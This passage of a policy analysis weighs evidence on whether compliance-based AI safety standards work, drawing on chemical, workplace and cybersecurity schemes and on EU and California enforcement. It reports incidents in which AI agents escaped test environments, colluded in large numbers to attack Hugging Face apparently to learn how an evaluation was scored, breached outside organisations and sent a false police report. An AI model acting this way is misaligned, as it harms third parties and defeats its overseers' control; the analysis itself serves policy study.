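A pass can also go out of date. For example, the chatbot that Paul and Nandy tested gave more answers with invented content after the company rebuilt its document collection. Smaller changes may matter too. METR believes that a task's exact wording and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a customer who rewrites the instructions may get different behaviour from an unchanged model.

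Testing each system separately can miss harm that arises when several interact. Two plugins that conform to the packaging standard can clash because they use the same name, though this is usually just a nuisance. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Evaluating a single agent could not have revealed that hundreds would cooperate.

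### Incidents as evidence

Even if all five premises hold, a developer might have been equally careful without the standard. Outcome data can test the whole inference at once. If developers that follow a standard cause less harm than similar developers that don't, the standard probably helps, even if nobody knows exactly how.

For AI, the most relevant outcomes so far are the incidents of 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation, including the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. These four companies received the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, so in a naive comparison, higher grades would go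 with more harm.

There are several reasons not to read the incidents this way. The known OpenAI and Anthropic breaches happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and a company that runs none cannot have an incident of this kind. A company also has to notice what its agents did. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and a company with poorer records might never have traced it. Finally, the public often learns of an incident only because the company discloses it.

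We can express this as a product. Let *λ* be the number of incidents per hour that agents run, *T* the number of hours, *d* the share of incidents that someone detects, and *s* the share of detected incidents that become public. The expected number of publicly known incidents is

*K* = *λ* × *T* × *d* × *s*

Suppose a careful company has two incidents per million hours, runs its agents for ten million hours, detects 80 per cent of incidents and discloses 90 per cent of those. The public will learn of about 14. A careless company has ten incidents per million hours but runs its agents for only one million, detects 20 per cent of incidents and discloses half of those. The public will learn of one. The careful company has one-fifth the incident rate but about 14 times as many publicly known incidents.

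The 2026 incidents prove that a company with a relatively good grade can still have a serious failure. Researchers can't tell from them whether grades or standards reduce the failure rate, *λ*, because estimating it requires the other three quantities, which nobody outside the companies knows. Laws that require incident reports should bring *s* closer to one, but researchers would also need to know how long agents ran and how closely the companies monitored them.

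### A voluntary code without penalties

Researchers have better outcome data in older industries. The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a deadly accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. All members had to adopt the programme. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from pollution prevention to emergency planning, but members set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Members assessed their own progress every year, with no outside verification required, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

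In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American law requires from factories, whether or not their owners were members. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. To add up different chemicals, they weighted each by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

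Large factories naturally emit more, so King and Lenox compared each one with what they would expect for its size and type of production. For a facility with *s* employees, they estimated expected emissions *E*\* separately for each sector and year:

*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

They subtracted *E*\* from actual emissions and standardised the result. A positive number means a facility is dirtier than its peers, and a fall from one year to the next counts as an improvement. A firm's score is the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

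Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members. In one analysis, they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on the standardised scale. In a stricter analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was in the same direction but not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

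Total toxic emissions from the industry nevertheless fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement since joining, even though firms outside the programme were improving at least as fast. In the firm-level analysis, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at non-members. In that case it could have reduced pollution without making its members any better than their competitors.

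The study has limits. Firms chose whether to join, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic emissions are also only part of what the codes covered, so members might have improved more in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

King and Lenox attribute the result to two problems. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and a member can adopt a code on paper without doing the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding as a third, since a failure often harms the whole industry rather than the firm that caused it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' programme for the American nuclear industry. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that programme highly successful in reducing the risk of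 accidents. It covered fewer companies, which competed less with each other, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Frontier safety frameworks look a lot like Responsible Care in its first years. Developers set their own thresholds, largely judge for themselves whether they have met them, and share a reputation that one company's accident could damage. The main difference is that nobody could yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI, because it depended on a law that made members and non-members report the same measure of harm for ten years. King and Lenox note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

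### Inspections by lot

When firms choose whether to follow a standard, researchers can't easily separate the standard's effect from differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't. Random selection avoids this problem, and California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections that way. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used these inspections to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the same title, the study compared how the two groups changed over time.

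In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or credit ratings. The drop in injuries is the strongest evidence from any of these fields that outside enforcement reduces harm. But the study measured the effect of being inspected, not of complying. Managers may have corrected the breaches inspectors found, or may simply have paid more attention to safety after the visit.

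A regulator could do the same for AI by randomising among the thousands of businesses that use it in areas such as recruitment, though not among frontier developers, because there are too few of them. It could also concentrate on the riskiest users. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, describes a later randomised trial of this kind by the same three researchers, which covered federal inspections of workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

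The regulator would also need enough harm to count. Suppose the uninspected group has *N* incidents and inspections reduce the number by a share *r*, so the inspected group has (1 − *r*)*N*. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the difference is about √((2 − *r*)*N*). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

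*rN* = 2.8 × √((2 − *r*)*N*)

Solving for *N* gives

*N* = 7.84 × (2 − *r*) / *r*²

Researchers would need about 1,850 incidents in the uninspected group to detect a 9 per cent reduction, and about 47 to detect a halving. Workplace injuries are common enough for such a study, but breaches by AI agents are not yet that common in public records, and waiting for 47 catastrophes would be unacceptable. A study might have to use less serious incidents and assume that whatever reduces those also reduces the serious ones.

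### Security checks and security breaches

Cybersecurity is closer to AI because the systems change quickly and attackers adapt. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, introduced in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of technical protection against common internet attacks. For the standard certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines a sample of its systems.

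Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, is based largely on surveys of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that never had a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But they also thought they would very likely have introduced the controls without a certificate. If that is true, certification itself changed little for them, although Pye Tait Consulting suspects some overconfidence. These opinions are also weak evidence of outcomes. Certified organisations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, probably because they knew more about the danger.

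Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. That is good evidence that the controls work when an organisation has them in place. It doesn't establish that certified organisations keep them working all year or suffer fewer breaches.

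One of the government's two figures on outcomes comes from a minister's speech, reported in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Organisations with and without the certificate may differ in other ways, because careful organisations are probably more likely to seek one and some holders get insurance packaged with the scheme. If the difference came entirely from the kind of organisation that applies, those organisations would have to be about 12 times less likely to claim than the rest, even without the controls. That seems a large gap, so the controls may well account for some of the difference, but the figure can't show how much.

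The other figure comes from a large wealth management company's supply chain. According to the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the company asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw about 80 per cent fewer security incidents. Because the company asked all of them, the result depends less on which businesses would have volunteered. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have introduced other protections at the same time. The Record notes that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs when the government declared the scheme a success. That doesn't prove the scheme failed, since attacks might have done even more damage without it.

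### Can an automated score predict vulnerabilities?

Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, is the closest match to the automated checks that researchers propose for AI. It checks a GitHub project for 18 security practices, such as reviewing code changes, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a weighted average.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 software packages. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about one more for every two points. The overall score explained only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models based on the individual practices explained at most 12 per cent.

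This doesn't mean that good practices cause vulnerabilities. The study included only packages that already had at least one reported vulnerability. These packages were also very popular, with 72 million downloads on average. More people look for faults in widely used software, so a high count can partly reflect how closely people are looking, as with AI incidents.

Three years later, Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found the opposite in 146,951 packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript software. They included packages without known vulnerabilities and controlled for age, size and popularity. They also measured a different outcome, the number of open vulnerabilities in a project and the software it depends on. Among similar packages, those scoring above the median had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than those scoring below it. The average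 package had 16.4, but half had no more than one.

Part of this result may be circular. One of Scorecard's checks is whether a project has unfixed vulnerabilities, and the overall score seems to include that check. With the weights Zahan and colleagues gave in 2022, and without the checks that return no result for most npm packages, it makes up about 13 per cent of the score. Ten open vulnerabilities would therefore lower a package's score by about 1.3 points. Higher scores would go with fewer vulnerabilities even if none of the practices had any effect.

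Zahan and Williams also analysed twelve checks individually, apparently without the one for vulnerabilities. Of the five most informative, four were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities: active maintenance, protection of the main version of the code, fixing the exact versions of outside software, and declaring a licence. The fifth, code review, was associated with more. Declaring a licence can hardly prevent a security flaw, so it is probably a sign of a careful owner, and the same may be true of some of the other practices. Packages with higher scores updated their dependencies sooner in general, but in the matched comparison they took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable ones.

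A researcher who automatically scored AI models or agent plugins and compared the scores with reported incidents would face the same difficulties. Popular projects would probably have both better documentation and more reports of harm. The researcher would have to include projects with no reported incidents, account for how much people use each project, and make sure that the score was not itself based partly on those incidents.

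### Why some schemes did better

Scorecard is a measuring tool with no penalties, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of schemes. The other four differ in who checks compliance and what a company can lose.

| Scheme | Who checks? | What can a company lose? | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The company itself | Membership, in theory | No faster improvement than non-members |
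| Nuclear industry programme | An industry institute, with a regulator behind it | Permission to operate | A scholar's favourable judgement |
| California inspections | State inspectors | Fines for violations | 9 per cent fewer injuries in a randomised comparison |
| Cyber Essentials | An outside body, with tests for the Plus certificate | The certificate, and contracts that require it | Large reductions, but without a randomised comparison |

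The schemes with better results all involved someone outside the company, and each company had something to lose. This fits King and Lenox's hypothesis from their study that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses later research, also lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. But four cases can't prove the hypothesis, especially since only one has randomised evidence.

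The schemes also differ in how closely their requirements relate to harm. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could satisfy the waste code by using less office paper. Cyber Essentials requires specific protections against common attacks. Workplace inspectors enforce rules about hazards with a long record of injuries. Nobody yet knows how much harm following many of the AI safety requirements would prevent, so even an outside inspector with strong powers might enforce a rule that does little good.

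Procedural audits would bring in an informed outsider, but the auditor would still measure a developer against the developer's own targets. The 2026 incidents suggest a narrower requirement, closer to Cyber Essentials. Before a developer runs a cybersecurity evaluation, someone independent could verify that the agents are isolated from outside systems and from each other. Inadequate isolation has already caused harm, and an inspector with access could check for it. Such a rule would do little about dangers that nobody has encountered yet, which are the main reason developers have frontier safety frameworks.

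## What low compliance shows about compliance-based standards

A compliance-based standard lists requirements and judges developers by whether they meet them. Almost every instrument discussed so far works this way, from the plugin specification to California's SB 53. A reader who learns that only 6.2 per cent of plugins conform to their standard, or that only 5 per cent of employers had posted a bias audit, may conclude that the whole approach has failed. The reasoning behind that conclusion has five steps:

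1. Measured compliance with AI standards is low.
2. The measurements track what developers really do.
3. The requirements that developers fail to meet matter for safety.
4. The cause lies in compliance-based standards as such, not in faults that someone could correct.
5. Therefore compliance-based standards do not secure safety.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the second is false, for example, the low rate may result from how compliance was measured. If the fourth is false, legislators could keep the approach and fix whatever is keeping compliance low.

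### Is compliance low, and does it matter?

Compliance is low under some standards but not all. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum passed an average of 74 per cent of the White House indicators, and twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. There seems to be no compliance rate for frontier developers' binding safety duties. The closest thing to an official count comes from the EU's AI Office, which wrote in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published the training-data summary required by Article 53 nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

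Unlike a search of Hugging Face, this count starts from companies that a regulator believes the law covers. But it comes without the total number of those companies. If there are 60, half had ignored the Office, and if there are 300, about a tenth had. The count also leaves out companies that had published nothing but were talking to the Office.

A defender of the first premise can answer that even the generous figures are low for promises this easy to keep. A large company can write a safety framework in a few weeks, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published one ten months after the deadline. This reply is fair for the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't apply to duties that take more work.

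The usual objection to the second premise is that silence is not a violation. The best reply is that closer inspection has tended to find more problems. New York's Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Researchers who can read only published documents cannot obtain such figures.

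These inspectors examined companies that had already published audits or come under suspicion, so their findings are weak evidence about the majority of companies, which had published no audits and drawn no suspicion. OpenAI itself counted the 80 cases of lost control, and they are not confirmed breaches of a rule. The measurements probably overstate non-compliance among small publishers whom the law may not cover, and understate it among large developers with many polished documents.

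Many of the unmet requirements have little to do with safety, which is a problem for the third premise. Most plugins failed because a single line was missing. The missing training-data summaries would mainly help copyright holders learn whether a company had used their work. But the White House commitment with the lowest score was securing model weights, and that low score matters a great deal if it reflects real practice.

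A missing document can be a warning sign even when the document itself does nothing. Plugin authors who included the line, for example, had mostly followed the rest of the standard too. But a requirement that is useful only as a sign of care stops being useful once a regulator enforces it, because careless developers will then meet it as well.

### Six explanations for a low rate

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because low compliance has at least six possible causes, most of which have nothing to do with the form of the standard. Each cause leads to different expectations about how compliance changes over time, which requirements developers skip, and what happens when a regulator steps in.

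| Explanation | Trend without enforcement | Trivial and costly requirements | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard is new | Steady rise | Developers meet the trivial ones first and the costly ones later | Speeds up a rise that was coming anyway |
| Developers have not heard of it | Flat, with jumps after publicity | Developers miss both alike | A letter works about as well as a fine |
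| Compliance costs too much | Rises as tools get cheaper | Developers meet the trivial ones and miss the costly ones, small firms most of all | A fine works if it exceeds the saving; some firms leave the market |
| Nobody is sure who is covered | Flat until guidance or a ruling settles it | Clear cases meet both; doubtful cases miss both | One ruling changes the conduct of many |
| There is no penalty | Flat, or falling as competition grows | Developers meet those that bring good publicity | The first large fine also moves companies that did not pay it |
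| Developers refuse | Flat | Developers may miss even trivial ones, and defend doing so | A court battle, with compliance depending on who wins |

The plugin results fit the first two explanations. Adding one line takes almost no work or money, so cost can't be why most authors left it out. Conformance was also higher in repositories created after the standard came out. If the White House scores reflect real practice, they fit cost or lack of a penalty better, since every company joined a government consortium but few showed that they secured their model weights.

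xAI supplies a case of open refusal. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs. xAI instead asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. xAI plainly knew about the law and believed that it applied. Cost may still be part of the explanation, since a company that thinks its data gives it an advantage will count disclosure as expensive even if the summary takes an afternoon to write.

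Unclear scope is harder to separate from refusal. Most of the employers that answered Consumer Reports claimed that New York's hiring law did not cover them. Some were probably right, but others may have chosen an interpretation that exempted them, and a survey can't distinguish between these groups.

The AI Office's August letters could help test these explanations. If most of the companies without a summary publish one soon after hearing from the Office, ignorance or newness becomes more plausible and refusal less so. But the letters also warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, so a company that had been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the law would respond the same way as one that had never heard of it. The Office could have separated these groups by first sending a plain reminder to a random half of the companies, though with only about fifteen in each half, the comparison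 could detect only a very large difference.

A low compliance rate can also have several causes at once. Most of the people who share models on Hugging Face may never have read the AI Act, while a few large companies have lawyers looking for its limits. A remedy for the first group would not change how those companies behave.

None of these explanations supports the fourth premise as it stands. The standards won't stay new, publicity can make them better known, guidance can clarify their scope, and legislators can add penalties. The best defence of the premise is that competition discourages these corrections, and it hardly matters that the faults can be corrected if they never will be. Gallagher expects developers who write their own rules to "converge on the weakest rules". She also notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing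 any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

This defence is weaker than it seems. It concerns rules that companies write for themselves, but a legislature can write the rules instead. If political resistance is strong enough to keep penalties out of compliance-based standards, it will probably also block the alternatives critics prefer.

### The enforcement record to December 2026

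If compliance is low mainly because there is no penalty, enforcement should raise it. So far there has been little enforcement to observe.

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before that date, its AI Office had been "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August by Mätzler's account and on 29 August by Mondaq's.

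One set of requests went to the companies without training-data summaries. Another went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Office may then evaluate the model itself.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments. The AI Act may not apply to these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they cover any model that escapes from testing and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide whether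 that interpretation is right.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of this seems to have led to a fine for a general-purpose model by early December.

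The AI Act's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. That day the Commission sent questions about such apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It sent them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they are not enforcement of the AI Act.

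California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December, and no penalty under it seems to be public. Its first test might have come in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attack on Hugging Face led the state to open a formal investigation and, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced, to serve OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September.

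California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The caption does not cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped from the test environment. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about similar attacks, so nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

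OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

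The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, but if it counted each misled customer, the total could be far larger.

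The record therefore consists of questions and one state lawsuit that leads with older laws. No fine is known under either the general-purpose rules or SB 53, so the record can't show that penalties fail. An unused penalty can still deter, but its size matters. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is tiny for a company like OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher puts at $730 billion. The EU's maximum is much larger, at 3 per cent of turnover, or $300 million for every $10 billion.

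### Whose compliance counts

Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion could still be false, because a standard that few developers adopt can still greatly reduce risk. An adoption rate counts every developer equally, but a handful of them may account for most of the danger.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, five carry 90 per cent of the total risk, 18 per cent each, and the other 95 share the remaining 10 per cent. Four of the five high-risk developers comply, as do five of the other 95, so the unweighted adoption rate is 9 per cent.

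To weight the rate by risk, add up the shares of risk that belong to the developers who comply. Call the result *W*:

*W* = (4 × 0.18) + (5 × 0.10 / 95) = 0.72 + 0.0053 ≈ 0.73

The risk-weighted rate is about 73 per cent, eight times the plain one. Let *e* be the share of a developer's risk that compliance removes. If *e* is 30 per cent, total risk falls by

*e* × *W* = 0.3 × 0.73 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. Now reverse the pattern, so that all 95 small developers comply and none of the large ones does. The plain rate is 95 per cent, but total risk falls by only 3 per cent. A researcher who published the two plain rates would have ranked the worse situation far above the better one.

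The weights in this example are invented, since nobody has measured real ones, and different weights change the answer. If the one large developer that doesn't comply carries 50 per cent of the risk, and the other four carry 10 per cent each, the weighted rate drops to about 41 per cent and the reduction to 12 per cent. That pattern is quite likely if the most reckless developer is also the one that ignores the standard. Legislators already weight developers crudely when they limit a law such as SB 53 to those above certain levels of computing power and revenue. Computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger, but they are easy to check.

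Adding up shares of risk also assumes that each developer causes its own separate harm. This is reasonable for fraud or leaked data, where ten careless companies do roughly ten times the damage of one, but it can be badly wrong for a catastrophe that one developer could cause alone.

Suppose that only the five large developers can build a model that would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A developer that ignores the standard has a probability *h* of letting the model's weights get out, whether by publishing them or by failing to stop a thief, and one that complies has none. If *k* developers don't comply, and their leaks are independent, the probability that at least one set of weights gets out is

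*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*

Suppose *h* is 90 per cent. If none of the five developers that matter complies, a leak is practically certain. If four comply, *k* is 1 and the probability of a leak is still 90 per cent. Raising compliance among these developers from zero to 80 per cent therefore reduces the probability by only a tenth, and nearly all the benefit depends on the fifth developer complying too.

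With *h* at 1 per cent, however, the probability of harm is 4.9 per cent if none complies and 1 per cent if four do, so the risk falls by about four-fifths, almost exactly in line with the weighted rate. The weighted rate is therefore a good guide only when each careless developer is unlikely to cause the harm. When a single careless developer is likely to cause it, even a very high rate of compliance gives little protection.

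### When everyone complies

Critics of compliance-based standards often combine the argument from low compliance with a separate one, that serious hazards would remain even if every developer complied. Measuring compliance can't support or refute this second argument, because it doesn't depend on how many developers comply.

The best example is the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California's governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, calls the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI accepts that there is a gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third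 party's security.

A developer can also meet a requirement that is too weak to help. Gallagher reports that xAI's coding model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on the same test, just inside the limit.

In the example with 100 developers, the first argument is about *W* and the second is about *e*. Raising compliance from 73 to 100 per cent would increase the reduction in risk from 22 to 30 per cent, the most that better compliance alone can achieve. Doubling *e* to 60 per cent, with compliance unchanged, would increase the reduction to about 44 per cent. A legislator who thinks the requirements are weak should therefore put more effort into strengthening them than into catching the remaining offenders, unless one offender is enough to cause the harm.

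The second argument shows only that a standard is incomplete, which is true of every safety rule. It becomes a strong objection when a developer or government treats compliance as proof of safety and stops looking for other dangers.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

Supporters of *binding rules and penalties* answer the fourth premise. They think compliance is low because companies face no penalty for ignoring a standard, and that large enough fines would change this. Gallagher worries that fines alone will make companies write thinner documents, which would raise *W* and lower *e*. She favours independent rule-making. In one version, proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the government would set the outcomes it wants, and government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for reaching them.

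Detailed safety rules can be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements add 23 per cent to the cost of concrete and 41 per cent to the cost of steel in American nuclear plants. Rules written too early may also entrench the wrong practices. Penalties, meanwhile, discourage candour. California's complaint prominently cites the 80 losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, which gives other companies a reason to report less. Legislators could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

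*Verifiable disclosure* addresses the second premise. If companies published evidence that others could check, a low score would show more than researchers' failure to find evidence. Wang and colleagues want governments to aim each commitment at the companies it suits, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that builds no models. They also suggest that, six months after making each commitment, companies report what they did about it. These reports should explain what a company changed because of the commitment, which a score for current practice can't show.

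*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, defends SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that the law is partly meant to produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own practices, government bodies verify the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. On this view, judging SB 53 by its compliance rate after one year overlooks much of its purpose. The paper concedes that California still needs stronger means of evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI's reported refusal to answer the state's questions suggests that verification is currently weaker than disclosure.

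Disclosure has drawbacks besides the security risk. xAI's lawsuit shows that a company may defend even a summary of its training data as a trade secret. If xAI's free-speech arguments succeed, they could threaten other transparency laws. Disclosure also does not change *e* unless customers or regulators act on what they read.

A third group would *make conformance visible* where people already share or install software. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check repositories and notify their owners, and a plugin registry could show which plugins pass the schema. This would give researchers a better count for the first premise and would probably work well for owners who don't know what is required. An owner who forgot one line could fix it the same day. The platform would have to pay for the checks, and owners would have to deal with the mistakes, since a program that can't tell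 who is covered will send warnings to people who have no obligation to comply. A visible badge also gives developers a reason to do only what is needed to pass the check. And a platform has no power over companies that release models through their own websites, which include most of those that carry the greatest risk.

*Cheaper automated compliance* addresses cost, one of the explanations that compete with the fourth premise. It should help small firms most, but it won't make an unwilling company comply or strengthen a weak requirement. O'Keefe and Frazier add that it works best if regulators automate their own work too. Otherwise, an agency whose staff read every document by hand would receive far more than it could check. Automation also introduces a new source of error for both companies and regulators, and it could delay the law if legislators wait for the tools to become good enough.

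The remaining proposals address the third premise and the argument from full compliance, because they don't rely on a list of requirements being complete. Most of their supporters would use them alongside checklists rather than abolish checklists.

A *safety case* requires the developer to argue that a particular system is safe enough in its actual use. If hundreds of agents will run at once, the argument must cover what they might do together, even if no rule mentions it. The EU's code for general-purpose models partly takes this approach. Before a signatory puts one of the most powerful models on the market, it must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable. But the developer writes the argument and has a strong incentive to make it persuasive. Reviewers need enough expertise and access to find what is missing, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Safety cases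 would therefore make adoption rates harder to calculate, since a program can't judge the arguments in the documents it counts.

*Embedded outside evaluators* work inside a company while it develops and tests a model, so they can see practice as well as documents. This addresses the second premise better than any published report could. The EU's code already calls for independent evaluations of new frontier models, and at least every six months for a developer's most capable ones, but it exempts models considered similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so an evaluator who visited for twenty days before a release would probably have missed them, while one who was there all year might have noticed that agents were leaving the test environment. Embedding evaluators exposes companies to leaks, and the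 public to the risk that evaluators who depend on a company for access will become reluctant to criticise it. Few people can do the work, and most of them could earn more at the companies they would be watching.

*Incident reporting* lets regulators learn about hazards that nobody had thought to list. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a critical incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Because California's deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it. A short deadline therefore does little without a duty to monitor, which OpenAI has asked California to add. Reports also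 come after the event, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

*Liability* means that a developer answers in court for the harm it causes or threatens, whether or not it met the standard. It covers hazards that no one thought to put on a checklist, and California is relying on this in using public nuisance law against OpenAI. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups seek a court order, not damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The incidents listed in the complaint include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

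If such suits succeed, a developer could no longer treat its own framework as the limit of its duties. But courts are slow, and judges would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where practice changes every few months. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over carries no greater legal threat than one that would bankrupt it once.
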